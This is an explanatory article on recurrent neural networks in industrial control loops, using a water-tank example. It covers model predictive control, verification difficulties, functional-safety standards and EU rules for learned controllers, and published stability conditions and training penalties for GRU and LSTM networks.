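# Robustness, verifiability and interpretability as obstacles to industrial control with recurrent neural networks

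## Recurrent networks in control loops and the three demands made of them

A recurrent neural network (RNN) carries a set of numbers, its hidden state, from one time step to the next, so its output depends on past inputs as well as the present one. Control engineers use RNNs mostly to predict how a physical system, which they call the plant, will respond over time, and sometimes to control it directly. The plant may be a chemical reactor, a distillation column or a vehicle.

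Research on neural networks for control goes back to the 1980s. According to Bonassi's doctoral thesis, *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory* (Politecnico di Milano, 2023), interest then declined because researchers lacked data, computing power and good enough networks, and it revived after 2000. Networks are attractive because they can model a plant from recorded data. Deriving the plant's equations from physics takes time and specialist knowledge, and engineers often have to repeat the work when the plant moves to a different operating point. Yet control engineers have been slow to adopt RNNs. Bonassi attributes this to the networks' generality, which makes it hard to prove properties that hold for all of them.

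### A tank, a valve and a controller that plans

A water tank two metres high has a drain at the bottom and a valve that sets the inflow. The operator wants a level of 1.2 m. Every ten seconds a controller measures the level, chooses a valve setting and applies it. This cycle is the control loop. If someone downstream opens a tap and the level falls, the next measurement shows it and the controller can respond.

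Model predictive control (MPC) is a way of choosing the valve setting by looking ahead. Suppose the level stands at 0.9 m. The controller has a model of the tank, and with it predicts the level over the next ten steps for some candidate sequence of ten valve settings. It scores each sequence with a cost, typically of the form

J = Σ (predicted level − 1.2)² + λ Σ (inflow − steady inflow)²

where the sums run over the ten steps, the steady inflow is the one that would keep the water at 1.2 m, and λ sets how much valve effort counts against accuracy. An optimiser searches for the sequence with the lowest J among those that respect the limits, for example an inflow between 0 and 10 litres a second and a predicted level below 1.8 m. The controller applies only the first setting of that sequence. Ten seconds later it measures the level and solves the whole problem afresh. If the tank has a cross-section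 of one square metre and the drain lets out about 3.5 litres a second at this level, a fully open valve should raise the water by 6.5 cm in the first step. If the water rises by only 5 cm, the new plan starts from the measured 0.95 m.

A simple feedback rule would be enough for one tank. MPC is worth the extra computation where many inputs and outputs interact and where limits matter, which is why, according to the *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of artificial intelligence in the sciences, industry has adopted it widely. In the tank problem, the limit of 1.8 m applies to the predicted level, so if the model predicts too low, the real water can rise above 1.8 m while the optimiser detects no violation.

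### What a recurrent model looks like

For a single tank an engineer can write the model down from a mass balance: the water gained in each step is inflow minus outflow. Now let the inflow reach the tank through a long pipe. The next level depends on the valve settings of the past minute, and the present level reading does not reveal them. A model of this tank needs memory, and an RNN provides it. In general form,

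x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k))

y(k) = g(x(k), u(k))

where k counts time steps, u is the input (the valve setting), y is the output (the predicted level) and x is the hidden state. The functions f and g contain adjustable weights, and training tunes these until the predicted outputs come close to those recorded from the plant. Control engineers write the equations of any dynamical system in this same shape, so they can at least try their existing theory on a trained network.

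Bonassi, Farina and colleagues (2022), in *On Recurrent Neural Networks for learning-based control*, a survey from the same Milan group, describe four families of RNN:

- A neural autoregressive network (NNARX) passes the last several measured outputs and inputs through an ordinary feedforward network, one without internal loops, and obtains the next output. Its state is just that stack of past data.
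- An echo state network has recurrent weights drawn at random and then left alone. Training fits only the output weights, which is a least-squares problem with reliable algorithms.
- A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries two vectors of hidden numbers. Learned gates, factors between 0 and 1, set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to write into it and how much of it to pass on.
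- A gated recurrent unit network (GRU) works on the same principle with one vector and two gates, and so with fewer weights.

The gates are meant to help the network retain information over long periods. They ease a training problem in which the error gradient vanishes or explodes as it passes back through many time steps.

### Model of the plant, or controller of it

Bonassi's thesis lists six uses of neural networks in control, among them filling gaps in a physical model and estimating how wrong an existing model is. The main distinction for assurance is whether the network models the plant or controls it. If it models the plant, a separate algorithm such as MPC uses the model to choose the inputs. If it is the controller, its output goes directly to an actuator such as a valve.

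When the network serves as the model, its errors affect the water only through the controller's decisions. If the network predicts levels slightly too low, the controller lets in a little too much water, the next measurement shows the excess, and the controller adjusts its plan. An engineer can also compare predictions with recorded levels before connecting anything. However, the optimiser searches for the inputs with the lowest predicted cost, and it can find them in regions where the training data were sparse and prediction errors make the predicted cost too low.

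When the network is the controller, its error is an error in the valve setting. Mechanical stops still cap the inflow, but nothing in the loop checks a predicted level against 1.8 m. In the tank described above, a valve left wide open raises the water from 1.2 m to the rim in about two and a half minutes. Engineers usually accept this risk because the network is fast. They can run a slow MPC offline many thousands of times, record what it does, and train a network to imitate it. The network then computes its output quickly and in constant time. Alternatively, they can use reinforcement learning, where the network improves by trial and error, usually in a simulator.

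The tutorial *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reports that networks trained to imitate MPC can have constraint guarantees if the design leaves a margin for imitation error. It adds that such networks have reached hardware in only a few applications, in power electronics, robotics and production control units for cars. For model-free reinforcement learning, it lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic". One remedy it describes is a safety filter, which checks each proposed input and alters it if it would lead to a constraint violation. The filters it reviews need a plant model to predict the input's effects, so the model's accuracy matters even when the controller was meant to work without one.

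### Why memory makes assurance harder

A feedforward network evaluated once makes one error, but an RNN predicting twenty steps ahead starts each step from the result of the last, so its errors can accumulate. If each step adds an error of at most 1 mm and multiplies the error already present by a factor a, the error after k steps can reach 1 + a + a² + … + a^(k−1) mm. Over twenty steps, this is just under 9 mm if a is 0.9, 20 mm if a is 1, and 57 mm if a is 1.1. Much of the theory of stable RNNs consists of conditions on the weights that, in effect, keep a below 1.

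A similar build-up occurs in proofs about networks. A verifier cannot run the network on infinitely many inputs, so it typically replaces each nonlinear unit with straight lines above and below it and computes bounds from those. The gap between the lines makes the bounds looser. In an RNN, this slack enters the next step through the recurrent connections and accumulates until the verifier fails to certify networks that are in fact robust, as Lin and Hong (2026) explain in *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement*. This failure is on the safe side, because the slack does not cause the verifier to certify networks that are not robust. Lin and Hong studied classifiers of images and pen strokes, not controllers, but the mechanism depends only on the recurrence, so it probably affects controllers too.

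Most verification methods were built for feedforward networks. One can apply them to an RNN by unrolling it, so that twenty time steps become twenty stacked layers. Marzari and Marchesini (2026) state in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the computation this requires grows exponentially with the number of steps.

Memory makes recurrent controllers harder to verify. A memoryless controller has one valve setting for a tank level reading of 1.2 m, but a recurrent controller may have many, depending on whether the tank has been filling or draining and how long ago the valve last moved. A verifier therefore has to consider every hidden state that real operation could produce, and no one has a formula for that set. Enclosing each hidden value in an interval is easy, but the resulting box includes combinations that no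 history of the tank could produce, and these may cause false alarms. Marzari and Marchesini argue that computing exactly what proportion of the feasible hidden states leads to bad actions is #P-hard, which puts it among counting problems that researchers believe are intractable. They instead estimate the proportion from samples, with a stated error and confidence.

No sensor measures an RNN's hidden state. Bonassi and colleagues note that the state variables generally have no physical meaning, and that an RNN usually has more of them than the plant it models. For example, an LSTM with ten units has twenty, even if it models a tank whose only state is its level. Before an MPC can plan with an RNN, an algorithm called an observer must estimate the current hidden state from measured inputs and outputs. A poor estimate leads to a poor plan even when f and g are exactly right. NNARX networks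 don't need an observer because their state consists of data the controller already has.

### The claim of 2022 and its three terms

Bonassi and colleagues had such problems in mind when they named robustness, verifiability and interpretability as three issues that "still hinder the widespread use of RNN for control". They explain the first two with a water tank much like the one above, in which an RNN predicts the water level from a controllable inflow.

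Robustness here means that a small change in the inflow never produces an abrupt change in the predicted level. Verifiability means that one can certify that the predicted level stays between zero and the full mark for every admissible inflow sequence. A network can meet either demand without meeting the other. If a designer restricts the output to the range from 0 to 2 m, the prediction may still jump from 0.3 m to 1.7 m when the inflow rises slightly. A network whose output changes smoothly can still predict a level of minus 10 cm. A network that always predicts 1 m meets both demands but is useless, so accuracy still has to be tested on data held back from training.

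The range check tests only whether the network predicts water levels below the floor of the tank or above its rim, which are physically impossible. It does not rule out an overflow. For that, the operator needs to know that the actual water will stay below the rim when the controller is running, and the tank can overflow even if every level the network predicts is physically possible.

Interpretability is the hardest of the three terms to define. Bonassi and colleagues first define it generally as the ability to explain something to a person in understandable terms. In engineering, they write, it mainly requires the network to be consistent with known physical laws. For the tank, this would mean that more inflow never lowers the predicted level and that the predictions never add water that did not flow in. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks usually mean instead that a person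 can say what an individual unit computes, for example that one unit tracks the water still in the pipe and another switches when the tank begins to drain.

Neither meaning of interpretability implies the other. A network can respect the mass balance even if nobody can decipher its hidden units, and a legible unit can compute something physically wrong. Interpretability can also be partial, as in the NNARX family. Bonassi and colleagues correctly call the states of these models interpretable, since they are past measurements, but an opaque feedforward network turns those measurements into a prediction. Agreement with physics helps an engineer decide whether to trust a prediction outside the training data, while readable units would help more with finding out why a controller took a particular action.

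The 2022 paper's claim that these three issues hold RNNs back rests on the expert judgement of people who build such controllers, not on a survey of plant managers. The *AI4X Roadmap* gives a partly different list for machine-learning MPC in the chemical industry: data availability, integration with existing controllers, and analysis of black-box networks. Only the last clearly overlaps with the Milan group's three. *Data-Driven Greenhouse Climate Regulation in Lettuce Cultivation* (2025), a study of MPC with LSTM and GRU models, reports that few researchers have rigorously assessed the accuracy, robustness and computing demands of such models in operational greenhouse control. It seems likely that the three demands are real obstacles, but that a network could meet all of them and still go unused because the data were poor or because nobody could integrate it with the existing control system.

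Bonassi and colleagues used a simulated chemical plant as their worked example. The topics they left for future work include deploying RNN-based control on real systems and testing whether it beats traditional schemes there.

### The network or the plant

Many results in this field are theorems about RNNs that are easily mistaken for theorems about factories. *Decentralised model predictive control of recurrent neural network models* (Ravasio, Farina and Ballarino, 2026) considers a plant made of several interacting subsystems, each with its own local MPC. In water distribution, one of the paper's examples, these could be tanks whose valves affect one another. Each local controller treats its neighbours' valve movements as a disturbance of limited size and tightens its own limits to leave room for it. The paper proves that, from suitable starting states, every local optimisation stays solvable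 and the whole system converges to the desired levels without breaking its limits.

The proof assumes that an RNN describes each subsystem. Its disturbance term represents the valves of neighbouring subsystems, and it has no term for the difference between the RNN and the real pipes. The method is demonstrated in simulation. These are not flaws in the mathematics, and engineers designing a controller from a learned model typically start by assuming that the model matches the plant. But Bonassi and colleagues themselves call this assumption very strong and, in most cases, unacceptable. Schoellig and colleagues note that stability guarantees in general are valid only under their assumptions, and that in learning-based control the description of the model error determines which guarantee is available.

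The tank makes the gap concrete. At any moment,

real level = predicted level + mismatch

Suppose someone proves that the predicted water level never exceeds 1.8 m. With the tank's rim at 2 m, this rules out an overflow only if the real level never exceeds the prediction by more than 20 cm, even after the drain has partly clogged and the level sensor has aged. Analyzing the network's weights cannot establish that, because the weights don't describe those changes in the drain and sensor. The same limit applies when the network is the controller. One can prove that its output always lies between a closed and an open valve, but drawing conclusions about the water level also requires a trustworthy account of how the tank responds.

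For any assurance offered for a learned controller, we should ask whether it guarantees something about the network or about the plant the network controls. The assurance might be a clause in a safety standard, a stability condition on the weights, a bound obtained from thousands of simulated runs, or a year of uneventful operation.

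## What safety rules and official guidance ask of a learned controller

Safety authorities start with the harm a plant could do and work back to the software that runs it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* applies this approach to learned software. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued it on 3 December 2025 with Australia's Cyber Security Centre (ACSC), the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means computers that monitor or run physical processes, such as the tank's level controller. The guidance is for owners of critical infrastructure and is voluntary.

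### The four principles of December 2025

The first principle is to understand the technology and its risks. One risk is model drift, in which a model loses accuracy because it receives data that its training set did not represent. Changes to the production process, such as a partial clog in the tank's drain, can cause drift. Another risk is lack of explainability. Engineers who cannot follow how a model reaches a decision have trouble diagnosing its errors and auditing it. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill to run the plant by hand.

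Under the second principle, operators should ask whether they need AI or whether an established method would do. The agencies also give their strictest advice on control here, telling operators to "limit active control of OT infrastructure by AI without a human in the loop". They cite safety and delays in computation. This advice is hard to apply literally to a control loop. The tank's controller chooses a valve setting every ten seconds, or 8,640 times a day, and nobody can approve each one.

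Under the third principle, which covers governance and testing, operators should test a system on dedicated equipment, then on realistic equipment outside production, and only then in the plant. They should also set thresholds at which control passes back to a system without AI. The agencies concede that most international AI standards fit office computing better than plants, and that AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires.

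The fourth principle, on oversight and failsafes, offers a more workable version of the human in the loop. When AI controls a process directly, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the agencies recommend that a person step in at defined points, triggered for example by a safety threshold or a second sensor. The tank's controller might work alone until the water reaches 1.7 m and then alert the operator. If the valve were stuck wide open, the operator would have about a minute before the water reached the rim. Operators should also log the model's inputs and outputs, set bounds that reveal drift, and add to their existing safety procedures how the AI can fail and how to bypass or replace it.

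The agencies ask for less on explainability. They encourage operators to explore interpretable models "where possible" and call it an open question whether current explanation tools are adequate for plants.

All of this applies to machine learning in general, and so to RNNs. The best-known sentence in the guidance, "AI such as LLMs almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", applies to them less directly. LLMs are large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, and the reason given is that AI can hallucinate, or fabricate a plausible but false response. An RNN that predicts water levels can be badly wrong, but it does not produce false reports for an operator to read. The guidance places predictive models mostly on the plant floor and LLMs mostly in business systems. However, it also warns that AI of any kind may be too unreliable to make critical decisions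 independently. The agencies therefore seem to rule out LLMs for safety decisions almost completely and to be wary of RNNs in the same role.

The guidance sets no numerical limits on drift or on how often a controller may fail. Its worked examples concern predictive maintenance, where a model recommends when to service a machine, and in one of them the model has read-only access to plant data. The guidance gives an engineer who wants to put an RNN inside a control loop a sensible list of questions, but no acceptance test for the network.

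### What a functional-safety assessor looks for

Functional safety means ensuring that a plant's protective functions work when needed. Its basic standard for electronic and programmable systems is IEC 61508, whose third part covers software. An assessment begins with a hazard analysis. For the tank, the hazard is an overflow, and the safety function might be to close the inflow when the level passes 1.9 m. The analysis also sets how often that function may fail. The developers must then show that they can trace each requirement to code and back, that their tests cover the software, and that the failure rate meets its target.

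In 2024 the international standards bodies ISO and IEC published a technical report, TR 5469, on how AI fits into this scheme. The Bureau of Indian Standards published an identical edition, *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The certification company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* explains that the report offers guidance and has no mandatory requirements. According to the report's drafters, mature functional-safety standards do not yet deal with AI, and some explicitly forbid it.

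Developers specify an RNN's behaviour with training data and a loss function instead of the written requirements used for ordinary programs. Clause 9.2.1 of TR 5469 identifies this as a problem for traceability, because a piece of behaviour can't be traced to an individual statement. For example, an engineer can point to the line of code that closes a valve at 1.9 m, but not to the weights that make an LSTM predict well near the rim.

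Clause 9.2.2 also covers interference between countermeasures. In ordinary safety software, engineers usually design the countermeasures for different hazards so that they do not affect one another, and then test each separately. They cannot do this with a network, because retraining it with added recordings of a clogged drain, for example, may also change its predictions for a clear drain. They then have to repeat the earlier tests.

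An RNN's memory adds a further difficulty. IEC 61508-3 lists stateless or limited-state design, in which software keeps little or nothing from one cycle to the next. Annex A of TR 5469, which reviews the 2010 edition of the standard item by item, marks this technique "not appropriate" for AI elements. Its absence does not rule out a network, since it is one of many listed techniques, but an RNN loses the simplification entirely because it carries a hidden state between cycles.

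For test coverage, the standard lists tests that execute every statement and branch of a program. One time step of a GRU runs nearly all of its code, because the network is a fixed sequence of multiplications and smooth functions with hardly any branches. Full coverage is therefore easy to reach and shows little. TR 5469 accepts these measures for a network's code but describes them as less informative than for conventional software, and it notes that the input space is hard to cover. For an RNN, that space consists of input histories. With only ten distinguishable inflows per step, there are 10²⁰ possible twenty-step histories.

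As a partial replacement, clause 9.3.3 proposes four checks on the test data:

- The data include every hazardous scenario from the hazard analysis.
- They cover the reasonable variations of each scenario.
- They are large and diverse enough to cover the states the system can reach.
- The network's results stay stable when inputs vary as one would expect in use.

The fourth check comes close to the Milan group's demand for robustness, although it samples the network's behaviour and does not bound it.

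Clause 9.5 permits an empirical case for the failure rate where proof is impossible. If the target is one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, demonstrating it with 95 per cent confidence takes about 300,000 hours of operation without a failure, or 34 years for one tank. A simulator can supply the hours faster, but the result is then only as good as the simulator. Clause 10.2.5 adds that such statistics assume test data sufficiently similar to production data, an assumption that drift violates. Formal proof could avoid the wait, but Annex A describes it as hardly possible for a whole AI application.

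### Where a recurrent network would fall

TR 5469 classifies AI by how well existing methods can assure the technology and by its role in relation to the safety function. Existing standards cover Class I technology. They leave gaps for Class II that developers can close with additional methods, and no known methods are sufficient for Class III. Usage levels run from Level A, where the AI works inside a safety-related system, to Level D, where it cannot affect the safety function. At Level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can influence it indirectly.

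The software libraries beneath a network can be Class I, but deep-learning models, according to the report, more likely belong to Class II or III. Mathematical work on RNNs could provide additional methods for moving a network from Class III to Class II, such as stability conditions on the weights and proofs about outputs, provided they address properties relevant to the hazard.

The report addresses both senses of interpretability. According to its introduction, when a known scientific relationship underlies a function, developers can obtain a transparent and sufficiently complete model and show that it meets functional-safety requirements. This favours networks with physics built in. The report is more cautious about reading a network's internal units. Clause 9.6 states that an explanation drawn from the middle layers is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing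 in other layers may invalidate it.

The classification also restricts models at Levels A to C to offline training during development, and permits learning in operation only at Level D. According to the introduction, this is because a model that keeps improving moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested. Engineers can still follow CISA's advice to update models continuously with new plant data if they retrain a copy offline, verify it again and only then install it. An RNN that adjusts its own weights while controlling a safety-relevant valve would not satisfy TR 5469.

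A successor, TS 22440, is in preparation, with separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The comment period on the committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026. According to the British standards body BSI, the series covers all types of AI technology unless the text specifies otherwise, so recurrent networks are included.

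### Aviation drafts and European law

The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE are jointly writing a recommended practice for certifying aircraft and air-traffic systems that contain machine learning. According to their August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, the first issue is limited to models that learn offline from labelled examples and do not adapt afterwards. It also excludes functions above assurance level C, the middle of a scale from A (catastrophic failures) to E (failures with no safety effect). The committee planned to publish the first issue in June 2026 and to cover reinforcement learning in a second.

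These limits depend on how a model learns and how much harm it could do, not on whether it has memory. An RNN could qualify under the first issue if it were trained on an MPC's recorded decisions, but not if it were trained by reinforcement learning. Like TR 5469, the committee attributes the underlying difficulty to a low-level design that a machine produced and that engineers cannot trace directly to functional needs.

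Article 15 of the EU AI Act, which is binding law, requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, including resilience to errors and faults. Developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, such as backup or fail-safe plans. Models may continue to learn in use, but developers must control the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Neither article requires a bound on how much a small change in input can change the output.

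The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and changed when duties for high-risk AI begin. Duties for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to National Law Review. Those for AI in products under EU safety law begin on 2 August 2028.

The Omnibus makes the Machinery Regulation the primary technical framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, the corrected date given by IBF Solutions. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* directs the European Commission to add health and safety requirements for such AI to the machinery rules, and to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in aviation rules. Until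 AI-specific machinery standards exist, manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act, according to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy (2026).

The texts make the three demands with different force:

| Text | Status | Robustness | Verifiability | Interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CISA guidance | Voluntary advice | Monitor for drift and manipulated inputs | Staged tests, no proof | Explore where possible |
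| TR 5469 | Advice on applying safety standards | Stable results under expected input changes | Tests and statistics, proof for parts | Useful, rarely sufficient |
| ARP6983 / ED-324 | Draft recommended practice | Limit unintended behaviour | Performance at set thresholds | Opacity treated as a certification gap |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Binding law with deferred dates | Appropriate resilience to errors and faults | Appropriate accuracy | Output that users can interpret |

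### Keeping the network out of the safety function

Engineers can avoid many of these difficulties by giving the network no safety function. Suppose the tank has a float switch at 1.9 m, wired independently of the controller, that closes a second valve in the inflow pipe. The switch stops the water whatever the RNN does, so the assessor needs evidence about the switch and valve but no proof about the network's weights.

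The standards allow this approach. The scope of TR 5469 includes conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and its automotive example separates a mission layer that drives the vehicle from a protection layer that can stop it. If the separation is good enough for Level D, existing standards suffice for any class of AI, even Class III, and the model may keep learning during operation. An operator who can reach Level D does not have to meet any of the three demands for the safety case, though they may still matter for product quality and for keeping the plant running.

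A float switch may not be enough to place the controller at Level D. One of TR 5469's examples of Level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. If the switch and its valve fail once in every hundred demands, a controller that lets the water reach 1.9 m once in ten years causes an overflow about once in a thousand years. A controller that does so every week causes one about every two years. Because the controller affects how often the switch has to act, an assessor could reasonably place it at Level C, where online learning is no longer acceptable and a Class III network has no known route to approval.

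The layer also has to be independent of the RNN and fast enough. If the switch uses the same level sensor as the RNN, one faulty sensor disables both. With the inflow valve fully open, water near the rim rises about 5 mm a second, so a switch 10 cm below the rim leaves roughly twenty seconds to stop the flow.

A human supervisor is a weaker substitute. TR 5469 warns that a person in the loop sometimes fails to reduce the risk enough and can add to it. Its example is a driver who takes over from an autonomous car he thinks is overcautious because he does not know that the road is icy.

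Another option is a supervisor function that lets the network act only within a safe range. Clause 10.2.3 describes its main drawback: simple limits can be so tight that the network merely reproduces the limiter's behaviour and loses its advantage. Wider limits require a plant model, as do the safety filters that Schoellig and colleagues review, so the quality of that model limits the quality of the supervisor.

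The kind of backup a learned controller needs depends on whether the plant has a simple safe state. For the tank, that state is a closed inflow valve. A reactor that generates its own heat may need active cooling for hours after the learned controller hands over, in which case the backup must be a working controller that someone has designed, tested and kept ready.

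## Gated networks trained to be stable

MPC, safety filters and supervisors all rely on a plant model. An RNN is a poor plant model if small differences in its inputs or starting state grow as it predicts. Control engineers at the Politecnico di Milano have derived conditions on the weights that rule out such growth. *Learning Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (Terzi, Bonassi and colleagues, 2019) gives them for LSTMs, and *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini, 2020) gives them for GRUs. An engineer can check the conditions on a trained network or enforce them during training.

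### Two definitions

Both papers use two properties from control theory. A system is input-to-state stable (ISS) if, for every starting state and every admissible input sequence,

‖x(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x(0)‖, k) + γ_u(max ‖u‖) + γ_b(‖b‖)

The double bars stand for the size of a vector. In the GRU paper this is its largest absolute entry, so a hidden state of (0.2, −0.7) has size 0.7. The function β bounds the remaining effect of the starting state after k steps. It grows with ‖x(0)‖ and falls to zero as k increases. The function γ_u is zero when the input is zero and rises with the largest input applied so far. The last term does the same for the bias b, a constant offset inside the network. It is needed because a network with a bias generally does not return to zero when its input does.

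Incremental input-to-state stability (δISS) compares two runs, a and b, of the same system:

‖x_a(k) − x_b(k)‖ ≤ β(‖x_a(0) − x_b(0)‖, k) + γ(max ‖u_a − u_b‖)

The β term bounds the gap caused by different starting states, and it decays to zero over time. The γ term bounds the gap that different inputs can sustain. If the inputs are identical, this term is zero and the two runs converge. A system that is δISS is also ISS.

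The water tank with a drain behaves this way. If two such tanks start with water levels of 0.5 m and 1.5 m and receive the same inflow, the fuller one drains faster, so the levels approach each other.

The definitions require only that suitable functions β and γ exist. A system can be δISS with a β that takes a week to decay and a γ too large to give a useful bound, so an engineer needs to know the functions as well as whether the system is δISS.

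### One unit with two different weights

Take a network with a single hidden number and no gates:

x(k+1) = tanh(0.5 x(k) + u(k))

The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and its slope never exceeds 1. It therefore cannot enlarge a difference. If two runs have inputs that differ by d, then

gap(k+1) ≤ 0.5 · gap(k) + d

Applying this repeatedly gives gap(k) ≤ 0.5^k · gap(0) + 2d. The network is δISS, with β(s, k) = 0.5^k · s and γ(s) = 2s. A constant input difference of 0.05 leads to a state difference of at most 0.10 in the long run.

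The bound is nearly exact for inputs near 0 and loose for inputs near 1. Inputs of 0 and 0.05 lead to states 0.099 apart, while inputs of 1 and 1.05 lead to states only about 0.01 apart. The bound is loose for the larger inputs because the proof uses the steepest slope of tanh everywhere, and tanh is almost flat there.

If the weight is raised from 0.5 to 1.5 and the input is zero, a run that starts at +0.01 grows by roughly half at each step at first, reaches 0.85 after fifteen steps and settles near +0.86. A run that starts at −0.01 settles near −0.86. With identical inputs, an initial gap of 0.02 has grown to 1.72. No β that decays to zero can bound this gap, so the network is not δISS. It isn't ISS either, although its state always stays between −1 and 1.

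### The condition for a GRU

A GRU replaces the single weight with a state vector and two gates:

x(k+1) = z ∘ x(k) + (1 − z) ∘ r

r = tanh(W_r u(k) + U_r (f ∘ x(k)) + b_r)

z = σ(W_z u(k) + U_z x(k) + b_z)

f = σ(W_f u(k) + U_f x(k) + b_f)

y(k) = U_o x(k) + b_o

The symbol ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) keeps each gate between 0 and 1. The update gate z sets how much of the old state the network keeps. The candidate r supplies the rest, and the gate f sets how much of the old state goes into r.

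Each new entry in a GRU's state is a weighted average of its old value and a number between −1 and 1. A state that starts in that range therefore stays there, whatever the network's weights, and Bonassi and colleagues prove that a state starting outside the range enters it in finite time. So a bounded state is not evidence that a GRU is well behaved, just as it wasn't for the single unit with weight 1.5.

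For δISS the question is again whether a gap shrinks. Assume inputs scaled to the range from −1 to 1, and starting states in the same range. The proof subtracts the equations of two runs and bounds each part, which gives gap(k+1) ≤ a · gap(k) + c · d with

a = z + ¼(1 + φ̄_r)‖U_z‖ + (1 − z)‖U_r‖(¼‖U_f‖ + σ̄_f)

For a matrix, ‖·‖ is the largest sum of absolute values along any row. The symbols σ̄_f, σ̄_z and φ̄_r are the largest values that the gates and the candidate can take, computed from the weights: σ̄_f = σ(‖[W_f U_f b_f]‖), σ̄_z = σ(‖[W_z U_z b_z]‖) and φ̄_r = tanh(‖[W_r U_r b_r]‖).

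The first term of a is the part of the gap that the update gate carries over. The second arises because the two runs may have different gate values. The difference in gate values is multiplied by the distance between the old state and the candidate, which is at most 1 + φ̄_r, and the slope of σ is at most ¼. The third term is the part of the gap that feeds back into the new state through the candidate.

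The network is δISS if a stays below 1 for every possible value of z. The hardest case is the largest one, σ̄_z. Setting z to that value and rearranging a < 1 gives the published condition:

‖U_r‖(¼‖U_f‖ + σ̄_f) < 1 − ¼ · (1 + φ̄_r)/(1 − σ̄_z) · ‖U_z‖

Plain ISS needs only ‖U_r‖ σ̄_f < 1. In a network with several layers, every layer has to satisfy the condition.

### The condition for an LSTM

An LSTM carries a cell state c and an output state h:

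c(k+1) = f ∘ c(k) + i ∘ tanh(W_c u(k) + U_c h(k) + b_c)

h(k+1) = o ∘ tanh(c(k+1))

y(k) = C h(k) + b_y

The forget gate f, the input gate i and the output gate o each have the form σ(W u + U h + b) with their own weights. Terzi and colleagues prove that the network is ISS if

σ̄_f + σ̄_o σ̄_i ‖U_c‖ < 1

where ‖U_c‖ is now the largest factor by which U_c can stretch a vector's ordinary length. The first term is the share of the cell that survives a step, and the second is the strength of the loop from h through the candidate and back. If the forget gate can reach 0.9, the loop has less than 0.1 left. Since σ̄_f is never below 0.5, the loop can never use more than half.

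The δISS condition follows the same reasoning as for the GRU but is longer, because a gap can pass through three gates and two state vectors. It consists of two inequalities, and a network that satisfies them also satisfies the ISS condition.

### A penalty in the training loss

Ordinary training has no reason to prefer stable weights. Standard training software such as TensorFlow does not accept constraints on the weights, so Bonassi and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

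L = average squared prediction error + Σ ρ(ν)

The residual ν is the left side of the δISS condition minus its right side, so it is negative when the condition holds. The sum runs over the layers. In the published experiment, ρ rises by 2 × 10⁻⁴ per unit of ν while ν is above −0.05. Below that value, the slope is a hundred times smaller, so making the network more stable than necessary during training reduces ρ very little.

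A penalty discourages violations of the stability condition but cannot rule them out. A separate check provides the guarantee by letting training stop only when every layer satisfies the condition and the validation error no longer falls.

The loss also excludes the first twenty predictions of each recording. The correct initial hidden state is unknown, so each run starts from a random one, whose effect takes time to fade.

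### What stability costs in accuracy

Bonassi and colleagues tested the GRU on a simulated plant with four water tanks and two pumps. Each pump feeds one upper and one lower tank, and the upper tanks drain into the lower ones. The network predicted the two lower levels from the pump flows alone. They recorded thirty experiments of 1,500 samples each, taken fifteen seconds apart, and used twenty for training, five for validation and five for testing. They trained two networks, each with three layers of seven units, and applied the penalty to only one.

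| | With stability penalty | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Average fit on test data | 97.05% | 97.21% |
| Mean squared error on test data | 4.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Training epochs | 640 | 383 |
| Residual ν | below −0.05 | above 3,000 |

A fit of 100 per cent is a perfect prediction, and 0 per cent is no better than always predicting the average level. The loss of 0.16 points is tiny, and the two networks' results on individual test runs overlap. With only one network of each kind, the difference may come from the random starting weights. The increase in training time is clearer.

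The residual above 3,000 does not prove that the second network is unstable, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary for stability. Residuals this large arise easily, since the factor 1/(1 − σ̄_z) alone is about 22,000 if one row of the update gate's weights adds up to 10. Large gate weights let a GRU retain information for a long time, so the condition also limits how long a certified network's memory can be.

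The LSTM paper used a simulated reactor in which an alkaline flow controls the pH of a mixture. De Carli, Previtali and colleagues (2026), in *Stability properties of Minimal Gated Unit Neural Networks*, give the fit of that paper's stable seven-unit LSTM as 96.5 per cent. That figure alone is not enough to judge how much accuracy was lost by requiring stability. Their own experiment on the same reactor data, with twenty sequences of 2,000 samples, gives a better indication because they trained each type of network thirty times from different starting weights.

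They worked with GRUs and with the minimal gated unit, a smaller relative in which a single gate does the work of both z and f:

h(k+1) = (1 − f) ∘ h(k) + f ∘ tanh(W u(k) + R (f ∘ h(k)) + b)

None of the networks trained in the usual way satisfied its δISS condition at any point in training. Those trained for stability had a slightly lower median fit, and their fit varied more from run to run. These results support the Milan group's finding that training for stability reduces accuracy only slightly, at least for a stable plant in simulation.

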